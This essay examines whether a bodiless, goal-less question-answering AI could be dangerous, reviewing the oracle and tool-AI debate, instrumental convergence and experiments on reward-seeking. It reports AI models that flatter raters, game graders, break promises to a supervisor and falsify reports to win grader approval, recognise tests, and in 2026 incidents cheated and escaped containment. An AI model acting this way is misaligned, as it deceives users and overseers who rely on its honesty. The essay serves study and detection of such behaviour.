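# Could a question-answering AI with no body and no lasting goals still be dangerous?

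## What a question-answering general intelligence is, and why it might be thought harmless

A question-answering system is an artificial intelligence whose only output is answers to people's questions. The older literature calls it an oracle. Someone types a question, reads the reply and decides what to do next; the system itself doesn't send emails or run machinery. A basic chatbot without web access or memory of past conversations comes close. But the debate over oracles began before chatbots worked well, and it concerns a more capable system with general intelligence, one that could answer questions about virology and contract law equally well. Some people think such a system would be safe however intelligent it became, because it has no goals, runs only when someone asks it a question and has no body. Others think its answers alone could lead to disaster through the people who act on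 them.

The definition of "general" can settle part of the dispute in advance. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, based on the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. They deliberately leave out motor skill and touch, so a system loses no points for having no body. It also loses none for having no goals of its own, although it must be able to plan a sequence of actions that would reach a goal someone else has named. One of the ten abilities is taking in new information and keeping it, so a system that starts afresh with every question could score at most 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored zero on this ability and 57% overall.

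*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of general intelligence, finds that this definition leaves out autonomous agency but does not state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) considers what a system can accomplish and sets aside how it does so, which is more useful when the worry is danger. If we assume that a system confined to text can think at least as well as an educated adult, the question is what harm could follow.

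### How a language model produces an answer

The nearest thing in existence is a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer usefully. A neural network is a large web of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between them are numbers, called weights, and training consists of adjusting those numbers whenever the network predicts badly. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Formally, as *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) sets it out, the model is a conditional probability distribution:

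P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

For any sequence of n tokens, in other words, it gives a probability to each token that might come next.

The system builds an answer one token at a time. Given a question about which metal is liquid at room temperature, the network might assign most of the probability for the next token to "Mercury". A separate piece of code draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a token that means "stop". The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and all the tokens before it. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can produce different answers.

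After this first stage, known as pre-training, a network continues whatever text it receives in the same vein, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* describes the simplest remedy, a program that alternates the user's text with the model's and adds a preamble, rather like the opening of a play script, with some sample dialogue. Developers then add a second stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the usual methods. One is to train on worked examples of the task. Another is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from human raters or from an automatic check of, for example, a mathematical result. Developers of the newer "reasoning systems" also train the model to write out intermediate steps, called a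 chain of thought, before it answers.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until the developers change them. Between questions, the model is a file on a disk. When someone asks a question, it works only from its weights and the text it receives.

The same model file can be used in very different products. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. For example, if the model's text contains a request for a web search, the scaffold runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as general-purpose models combined with tools, such as memory and a browser, and the code that connects them. So the network inside an agent may be identical to the one that answers questions in a chat window.

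### Oracles, genies and tools

Philosophers had worked out much of this before language models could do much. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most later work starts from *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes it as a confined machine with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages.

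An oracle was attractive partly because it looked easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acts on its own, but according to the companion paper, they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The same paper treats an oracle as safer than an AI free to act, but still warns that it could manipulate people, or that they could come to depend on it so heavily that they would not dare to switch it off.

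Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with three other types of AI: the genie, the sovereign and the tool, which does not pursue goals. In *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom's case for preferring an oracle to a genie is that anyone who plans to confine a genie might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions. But he also thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, and that their order of safety was less obvious than it looks. On this account, an oracle could be either a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent whose only available action is to answer.

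People kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, declined to recommend it in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), partly because it seemed to neglect the distinction between tools and agents. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. One could fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to the program's behaviour, as one could to any behaviour, but no such function drives the program, so nothing would lead it to trick anybody.

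Karnofsky then put the distinction in the form of two short programs, which differ only in their last step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | From data D, compute the action A that scores highest on measure P | Display A, with its likely effects and the main alternatives |
| Agent | From data D, compute the action A that scores highest on measure P | Carry out A |

Tool AI is software that works out and displays options but does not carry them out. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate working out an option from carrying it out, and Karnofsky believed they could do so with nearly all modern software. The tool's instructions are to calculate and display options, not to maximize P in the world. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. It might misread a question and rank a poor option first, but nobody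 should expect it to deceive.

This distinguished the tool from the oracles in the Singularity Institute's discussions, which Karnofsky found to be either hostile agents in a box or agents carefully engineered to want to be helpful. A longer copy of the objection, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, includes Karnofsky's answers to some likely replies. One is that scoring options well may require more data, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answers that a tool treats D as fixed and, if more data would help, displays a recommendation to collect it. Karnofsky also complained, fairly, that a much-cited 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro defined an AI as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting, which assumes the point in dispute. The LessWrong entry likewise follows a taxonomy that classifies any system without goals under "non-AIs", however well it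 answers questions.

A language model resembles Google Maps only in that its output can simply be displayed to a person. Karnofsky's sketch also has an explicit measure P and a list of scored candidates that a person can inspect, and a language model has neither. It has a distribution over next tokens, shaped by training, and any weighing of options happens inside the weights or in the chain of thought. It is therefore easy to verify that the output is confined to text, but the claim that nothing inside the model resembles a goal needs a separate argument.

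Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute was among those who replied quickly. The essayist Gwern later argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools tend to turn into agents.

### The argument in four premises

No single author puts the case for harmlessness in quite this form, but its parts are common enough, and some well-known AI researchers, Yann LeCun among them, still defend versions of it:

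1. The system has no goals.
2. It is present only when someone asks it something.
3. It has no body.
4. A system that lacks all three (goals, presence in time and a body) cannot bring about a catastrophe.

In premise 1, goals are outcomes that a system works towards across separate conversations. Completing the current answer does not count as a goal, because if it did, the premise would be false even of a pocket calculator. In premise 2, presence in time means running continuously, with memory, and being able to act without being asked. A body senses the physical world and acts on it, and premise 3 concerns the world outside the box. The companion paper on Oracle AI notes that anyone who thinks intelligence requires a body could give the machine one inside the box and still let only answers out. A workable threshold for catastrophe comes from the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical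 AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which addresses harms "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

The argument is valid, and it is appealing because a machine that satisfies premises 1 to 3 roughly lacks the motive, opportunity and means that a detective looks for in a suspect. But many disasters have no culprit, or have one who used somebody else's equipment. One could in principle check premises 1 to 3 by examining the system, but that would not establish premise 4, which is a claim about how catastrophes happen.

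### Three meanings of "risk"

People who argue about whether an oracle is risky often have different dangers in mind. Shah and colleagues sort the dangers of AI partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, and a similar sorting helps here.

One possibility is that the system itself steers events towards an outcome its makers did not intend. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment. In one of their examples, which involves only answers, an AI gives confident replies that stand up to human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong. (They use "know" broadly enough to include a bias instilled by training.) Premises 1 to 3 bear directly on this kind of risk. A system without a persistent goal has nothing to steer towards, and without presence or a body it could steer only slowly and indirectly at best.

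Harm can also occur without anyone intending it, when someone acts on an answer that is wrong or leaves out something important. Premise 1 is slightly reassuring, since a system with no goals has no reason to slant its errors in any particular direction, but its answers can still be wrong. Premises 2 and 3 hardly matter, because the person who takes the advice has a body and can keep acting on it over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. Shah and colleagues think honest mistakes by an AI are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. That seems reasonable for a single error that someone can catch, but it is less reassuring when very many people act on the same flawed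 advice. Shah and colleagues separately classify harms that correcting one person or one system would not have prevented as structural risks.

A person can also misuse the system to do deliberate harm. The user then supplies the goal, the persistence and the body that the system lacks according to premises 1 to 3. Premise 3 still offers some reassurance, because a would-be poisoner needs materials and a laboratory as well as instructions. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is hard to tell how much these material barriers still hold people back. The report notes that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

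Karnofsky had seen this from the start. The tool idea goes back to a phone call and some emails in May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Singularity Institute. In the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky imagines a two-line program in which one line predicts the result of a hypothetical action and the other prints the prediction. Tallinn replied that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program, in effect a scaffold, that keeps asking, for instance, which data to send over the internet so as to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky worried more about the human user. Anyone who had the two-line program could pursue almost any aim with it, even control of the world, and for that reason Karnofsky called it "an enormously dangerous entity".

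## Whether such a system has goals

Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that a program like Google Maps wants anything. Premise 1 extends that idea to a system that can answer questions about almost any subject. How well the extension works depends partly on the meaning of "goal", a word that people on both sides of the argument use in at least five senses.

### Five things people call a goal

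The most familiar kind of goal is an evolved drive. Hunger, fear of death and the wish for rank exist because ancestors who had them left more offspring. A language model has no such ancestry and has never needed to eat or compete for rank.

The word "goal" can also refer to the training objective, a number that training pushes up or down, such as the prediction error in pre-training or the score in reinforcement learning. Every language model is trained with such an objective, but the network may learn something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two well-known cases. One program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but learned to run to the right instead. Another was trained to spot pneumonia in X-rays, but learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture.

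An aim inside the model would be a computation that represents some outcome and steers the output towards it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by the computations that influence their actions, and quotes a very simple example: if something that looks like trash appears near the centre of view, grab it. A machine with enough rules like this could clear a room without representing a clean room anywhere. A question-answering model might consist entirely of such rules or might also contain aims, and its output format doesn't show which.

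A system can also have an aim within a single task. A reasoning model that uses thousands of tokens to look for a proof, dropping one approach and trying another, is working towards the proof in any ordinary sense of the words. The user supplied that aim, and it ends with the answer. Premise 1 allows for aims of this kind.

Finally, a model can imitate a character who has aims. If a user asks for Lady Macbeth's side of an argument, the model will write lines for someone who wants a crown. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* illustrates this kind of imitation with the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start, but a language model can give consistent yes-or-no answers without having chosen one. If the user regenerates the final reveal several times, the model may name a different object each time. A chatbot that begs its user not to switch it off may likewise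 be continuing a familiar script about machines. Such imitation could still be dangerous if the chatbot controlled the switch, but a question-answering system can only produce text.

Premise 1 rules out only a persistent goal. In a model without memory, only the weights carry over between conversations, so a persistent goal would have to be an aim represented in the weights or the aim of a character that the model plays nearly every time. The second possibility is plausible because developers train a model to play one character, the helpful assistant, in all its conversations. If that character had an aim, it might not matter much to the person reading the answers whether the model had the aim or was imitating someone who did.

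### The case that it wants nothing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. We tend to assume that they come together because humans have both. But social animals have this drive because it evolved in them, and there is no reason to expect a machine without that history to acquire it just by becoming more intelligent.

This argument seems right about evolved drives, and it is a good answer to anyone who expects a brilliant machine to want power because some brilliant people do. But it leaves open whether training could produce something else with similar effects.

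Milton Mueller, a scholar of technology policy, went further in December 2025. Preferences, in Mueller's view, belong to living things, and people who find them in a machine are anthropomorphising it. One can see the appeal of this. An animal that makes bad choices may starve, whereas nothing goes badly for a file on a disk when it gives a poor answer. Mueller also has an explanation for the laboratory experiments in which models deceive people or disobey them, which is that the models had received conflicting instructions. If a system cannot satisfy both of two instructions, it will break one of them, and it takes no will of its own to do that. (Mueller's separate argument, that a machine would lack the physical power to do much harm, concerns premise 3.)

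Part of the disagreement is about words. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism, much as people say that a plant seeks sunlight. He means that a system trained by trial and error acts as if it wanted the things that earned it a high score in training. His argument doesn't require the system to have experiences. Mueller could accept the plant example because a plant is alive, but a chess program, which has no preferences in Mueller's sense, will still capture an opponent's queen.

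The point about conflicting instructions is harder to dismiss, because researchers did set up a conflict in many of the experiments. But a conflict explains only why a model has to choose. If the instructions stay the same and the model's choice changes with, say, what it believes will earn a high score, then the instructions can't be the whole explanation. Some researchers have tested for this.

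### What would follow if it had a goal

The usual reply to LeCun is that an AI might seek power even if nobody builds in a desire for it, because almost any other goal might lead to the same behaviour. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that many different final goals give a reason to seek the same means, which is called instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, and getting resources, information, better thinking and more options. For example, a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being destroyed, even if it doesn't fear death, because it could not then fetch the coffee. Most of these means are forms of power, in the broad sense of the ability to bring about what one wants.

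However, the thesis applies only to agents, a condition that people who cite it sometimes forget. Tarsney describes agents roughly as systems that have goals in the external world, hold beliefs about that world and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Tarsney notes in the same paper that language models "aren't particularly agentic on their own". If a question-answering system has no goal beyond finishing its current answer, the thesis applies only to means of finishing that answer. More computing time might help, but the system could get it only by persuading the reader to provide it.

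Tarsney also states the idea mathematically. The agent faces a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and every path ends in an outcome. A utility function u gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks whatever has the highest expected utility. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws u at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. Roughly, a means is convergent if an agent with a randomly drawn u is more likely than not to pursue it.

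A tiny example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, X, Y and Z. Turning left leads to X for certain, while turning right lets the agent choose between Y and Z later on. Ignoring ties, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the agent's favourite, and the agent turns right whenever its favourite is Y or Z:

P(right) = P(max(u(Y), u(Z)) > u(X)) = 2/3

Two times out of three the agent takes the path that keeps its options open, although u gives no value to options as such.

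Philosophers disagree about how widely this thesis holds. Dmitri Gallow (2024) accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power-seeking is one of them. David Thorstad (2024) argues that the reinforcement-learning theorems on power-seeking do not show what they are supposed to show. As Tarsney points out, both argue that nobody has supported the thesis properly, but neither offers a general proof that it is false. The theorems do rest on narrow assumptions. For instance, they typically assume that the agent maximises a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less, and some also assume a very particular kind of environment.

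Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict very much. Power is a convergent means under several formal definitions, but in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well from that position as from any other, whatever it wanted.

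A machine that can only type answers has no obvious path to absolute power, so the instrumental convergence thesis is weakest in the case where premise 1 needs testing. The mathematics also treats goals as drawn at random, which is not how developers produce real models. A model trained to please human raters might acquire a goal it could achieve with modest means. Instrumental convergence shows that lacking an evolved drive isn't enough to make a machine safe, but it cannot show that a question-answering system has a goal in the first place. That has to be investigated by looking at how the system was trained.

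### How training could supply one

In a run of incidents in 2026, AI agents cheated on tasks and escaped containment. Bengio, writing afterwards, traces such behaviour to two sources. The first is imitation. In pre-training, a model learns from text written by people with goals, so the patterns it picks up include those goals. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing, so a model gets plenty of practice at producing them.

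The other source is reinforcement learning, which Bengio divides into three kinds. Developers train a model to reason toward answers that a program can check, to act in the world with software tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of (or that another AI predicts they would approve of). A developer who wanted a pure question-answering system could skip the training with tools. The other two kinds would be hard to give up because they contribute much to the quality of the answers.

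Approval is an especially vague target because raters cannot spell out everything they approve of. A model can also flatter or mislead them. The familiar result is sycophancy. Text that agrees with the reader often scores better than text that is true, so the model learns to agree, sometimes with tragic consequences for people who bring it a false belief. This happens in ordinary question-and-answer conversations, without tools or memory.

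Bengio goes further and argues that to anticipate what more capable systems will do, we should ask what a rational goal-seeker would do. He reasons that a goal-seeking system searches, approximately, for actions that achieve its goals, and that a larger model that has trained for longer searches better. On this view, the misbehaviour could get worse as capabilities grow unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. The change he proposes is a non-agentic design called Scientist AI.

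An as-if description of a system's goal can fit its past behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. During training, the coin-collecting program behaved exactly as if it were pursuing the coin, but a prediction that it would act like a rational coin-seeker in a new level would have been wrong. So the diagnosis gives us good reason to expect a system that developers train on approval to learn some aims or habits, but we can't use it to work out which ones.

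In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model is reward-hacking when it takes actions that its designers did not intend but that earn a high reward. It is reward-seeking when it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A program that was supposed to race a boat, but went round in circles collecting points instead, was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model may also be reward-seeking without reward-hacking. For example, it may notice that it could cheat on a programming test, reason that the grader would probably catch it, and do the work honestly. Someone who saw only the finished work would find nothing wrong with it.

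Flattery could arise in either way. Training might have strengthened it as a habit, with no more of a goal behind it than the boat had. Or the model might represent the process that scores its answers and work out which answers would score highly.

### Experiments on reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that does what its developers intend. The two act identically as long as the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's output) rewards the intended behaviour. So the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

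They did this by training a model further on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos. One set might describe a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python, and another set a world in which users prefer the opposite. Each set had about 4,600 documents. The documents described what the grader or the users liked but never how a model behaved, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour. The researchers avoided stating the preference in the prompt because the model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

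Two opposed preferences are necessary because one alone proves little. According to OpenAI's account of the work, a model that learns of the grader's preference about loops and adopts it might be trying to please the grader, or might have inferred that users share the preference. A model made this kind of inference in early trials with a single authority. The team had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read documents about a preference in European law, it concluded that the leadership must endorse European law and followed it.

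So the researchers made two copies of each model. In one, the grader G prefers feature f and some other authority D prefers the alternative, written ¬f. In the other copy the preferences are swapped. If R is the rate at which a copy uses feature f, the measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

A positive number means the model's behavior favors the grader. For most comparisons, the team converted each rate R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

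The researchers first tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They had trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two of them, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned that way, and the researchers think they trained the user-pleasing version less thoroughly than the others.

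They then took four snapshots of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, from a single run of reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. For each snapshot they made 36 variants, one for each combination of three neutral features of coding style, six pairings of authorities and two directions of preference. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. When the grader wasn't one of the two authorities, the measure changed little between snapshots. That makes it less likely that later snapshots had simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

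Coding style is harmless, so the team repeated the exercise with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could complete the work only by using it. In one copy of the model, the documents had taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; in the other, the reverse. With about 300 attempts per condition, the share of broken promises was as follows:

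| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the difference grows from roughly 0.7 to 4.2. The late snapshot had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any documents, so learning that the leadership wanted honesty hardly changed its behavior, whereas learning that the grader wanted honesty made a very large difference. In one example, which Højmark and colleagues chose for its clarity, the model recalls the leadership's view of broken promises, reasons that the grader runs tests that would fail if the model gave up, then makes the promise and breaks it. Results were similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

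The invented documents did add another pair of conflicting demands, and Mueller could reply that this is all they did. But the early and late snapshots faced the same pair, and the late one resolved the conflict in the grader's favour far more consistently. Something in the model had changed during training, which the conflicting instructions don't explain.

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained until they cheated on programming tests. On one feature of coding style, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

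These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming problems, and the snapshots had not had the safety training that a released model would have. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, and did not find it. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their own documents to work, and they warned that a null result on a new model could mean only that the set-up was poor. It is too early to conclude that reinforcement learning inevitably produces reward-seeking, or that the o3 result was a fluke.

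The broken promise involves a tool, which a pure question-answering system would not have. In the short Python problems, the model receives a problem and writes a solution without using tools. Its lean towards the grader on these problems still rose almost steadily through the run, so reward-seeking can affect plain answers too.

A system that seeks reward may still lack a persistent goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so separate copies of the model generally have no common goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an even narrower variant that cares only about the return on a single action. Such a system has no reason to plant something in one answer to benefit another. However, the test cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval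 to protect some further aim, for instance by avoiding modification, because the two look alike while a grader is present.

Even a system that seeks reward only briefly will tend to err towards whatever looks right to a grader, and a person checking the answer is least likely to catch those errors. This weakens one reassurance that premise 1 seemed to offer, that a system without goals has no reason to slant its errors in any particular direction.

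### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model can earn high rewards without representing a reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good response to every training problem. This raises the question of when reinforcement learning would produce reward-seeking rather than a collection of local habits.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for this sort of question. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model, and the researchers checked it against several real training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

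*Physics of RL* gives some intuition for why, using a simpler toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into reward-seeking ones, which involve reasoning about the reward, and ones that rely on local skill, and it supposes that training strengthens whichever kind scores better. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts out more effective and local skill does not improve too quickly, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves faster. With many environments, training in one also affects the others. For a student, a trick for geometry problems doesn't help much with a history essay, but the habit of asking what the examiner wants helps with both, so each success with that habit in one subject makes the student more likely to use it in the next.

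In this toy model, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still take over if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. This result depends on the assumptions in the model. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking is more effective on average than local skills and transfers between environments at least as well, and it ignores the possibility that improving at one also improves the other. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mostly produce general competence.

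Still, this bears directly on premise 1, because a system that can answer questions about virology and contract law has to learn from a very wide range of problems. If the prediction is correct, the generality that makes the system useful also makes it more likely to acquire an aim that nobody intended. That risk would be much lower for a narrow tool such as a route planner.

### What would count as evidence of no goals

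Asking the system whether it has goals does not help, because a model that denies having them may be playing a modest assistant, and one that announces a plan to conquer the world may be playing a film villain. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences openly in a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

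Good behaviour is also weak evidence, because a model that seeks approval and a model that does what its developers intend give the same answers when the intended answer is also the one that wins approval. This is why the experiments were needed. Reading the chain of thought is more informative, but it doesn't reveal every case. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late snapshots of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of cases and chose their final action to suit it in 39 to 42%, so they must sometimes have acted for the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on the internal activity of its own models, in which a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

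Better evidence would start with a positive control. Researchers could plant a known aim in a copy of the system, show that their test detects it, and then run the same test on the original. Finding nothing in the original would then be informative. But even a planted aim can be hard to find, as with the user-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b. Researchers could also alter the network's internal representations. When Anthropic suppressed a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, according to Højmark and colleagues. If researchers searched with methods that had worked on other models and found no representation with that kind of influence, that would count in favour of premise 1.

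All such tests look for particular aims. A test of whether a system favors its grader over its users gives no evidence about an aim that involves neither, and nobody can list every outcome that a network might represent. Testing can make it more credible that a system lacks a given goal, but a claim that it has no goals would have to depend on knowledge of how its developers trained it and why that training would not reward having one.

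Researchers could look for one general sign of a persistent goal. If a system works towards some outcome across conversations, the expected consequences of an answer must influence what it says. Researchers could therefore teach two copies of a system opposite beliefs about what will happen after people read its answer, then ask both a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on those consequences. If the answers differ systematically, the system is choosing them partly for their consequences. If they stay the same over a wide range of questions and consequences, the system probably isn't working towards an outcome in the world, though it might still adjust its answers to please whoever marks them.

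## Whether a system that runs only when asked can act over time

To work towards an outcome across conversations, a system needs something that lasts from one to the next. Premise 2 suggests that a question-answering system has no such thing, because it runs only when someone asks it something. This is very nearly true of a bare language model.

### What happens between two questions

Suppose somebody asks a model a question at nine o'clock and another at noon. The servers may spend those three hours on other people's questions, but no computation continues on behalf of this conversation. Since the weights stay fixed, the model can use the morning's exchange only if something feeds the text back in. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call the company's Claude models from their own software, describes the interface as stateless, which means that the programmer's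 software has to send the whole conversation again with every new question. (An optional feature, still in testing, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers, but deletes it within an hour of its last use.)

The history can also be made up, since programmers can write the model's earlier replies themselves, according to the same guide. If one of them inserts a reply in which Claude agreed to answer only in rhyme, Claude has no private record to check it against, so what it can know of its own past depends on whoever controls the transcript.

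A system that runs only when asked does nothing between requests. It can't start a conversation, wait for a good moment, watch for its operators to go home, or notice that it has missed an opportunity. Much of the familiar story of a machine that bides its time therefore doesn't apply to it.

Pausing between requests does not in itself do much to prevent a system from acting over time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, points out that a computer can halt for any length of time and then resume, so people could suspend an AI for the length of a space voyage. Similarly, someone with no memory of the earlier moves could play a good game of chess by post if every postcard listed them, and might carry out a consistent attack over several months.

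The weights can also store a response to circumstances that have not yet arisen. If training left a model with a habit of answering differently whenever the prompt mentions a date after 2030, the habit could still take effect then, even if the model had not been kept running in the meantime.

### How text carries over

A long conversation is the simplest kind of continuity. If a model proposes a ten-step plan in its second answer, it will receive that plan again before it writes its fortieth answer, and will probably build on it. Some users return to the same conversation for months. But everything that carries over is in the transcript, which the user can read.

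Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next. At first, ChatGPT saved a fact mainly when it got a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that since April 2025 ChatGPT has also drawn on all of a user's past conversations, unless the user turns this off. It does this through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which goes through the chat history and curates the memories. In *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, Gangwar (2026) reported on a newer version that also revises memories as time passes.

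So something in this product does run between questions, and premise 2 is strictly false of it. However, the background process only revises notes. It does not monitor the world and act on what it finds, although OpenAI now sells agents that do act unprompted. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a summary page where users can read and correct what ChatGPT has stored. Hendrycks and colleagues also count memory towards general intelligence.

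Users also copy text between conversations by hand. Someone who likes an answer may paste it into a new conversation the next day, paste it into another company's chatbot, or post it online for others to paste, as some people have done with a chatbot's whole persona. This doesn't require a memory feature, so the developer has no setting that would stop it.

### When answers become training data

A model's answers can also affect the weights of later models. Developers use language models to write training examples, filter pre-training text and judge other models' outputs. They may also train on conversations with the public. According to OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if users have left a certain setting on. By default, it does not use business and education customers' content this way.

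OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Staff traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a training reward happened to favour metaphors about creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI says this happened partly because reinforcement learning does not confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded, and partly because developers reuse a model's answers as worked examples in later training. The worked examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins, and that model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI gives no figure for how much of the spread came through reused answers.

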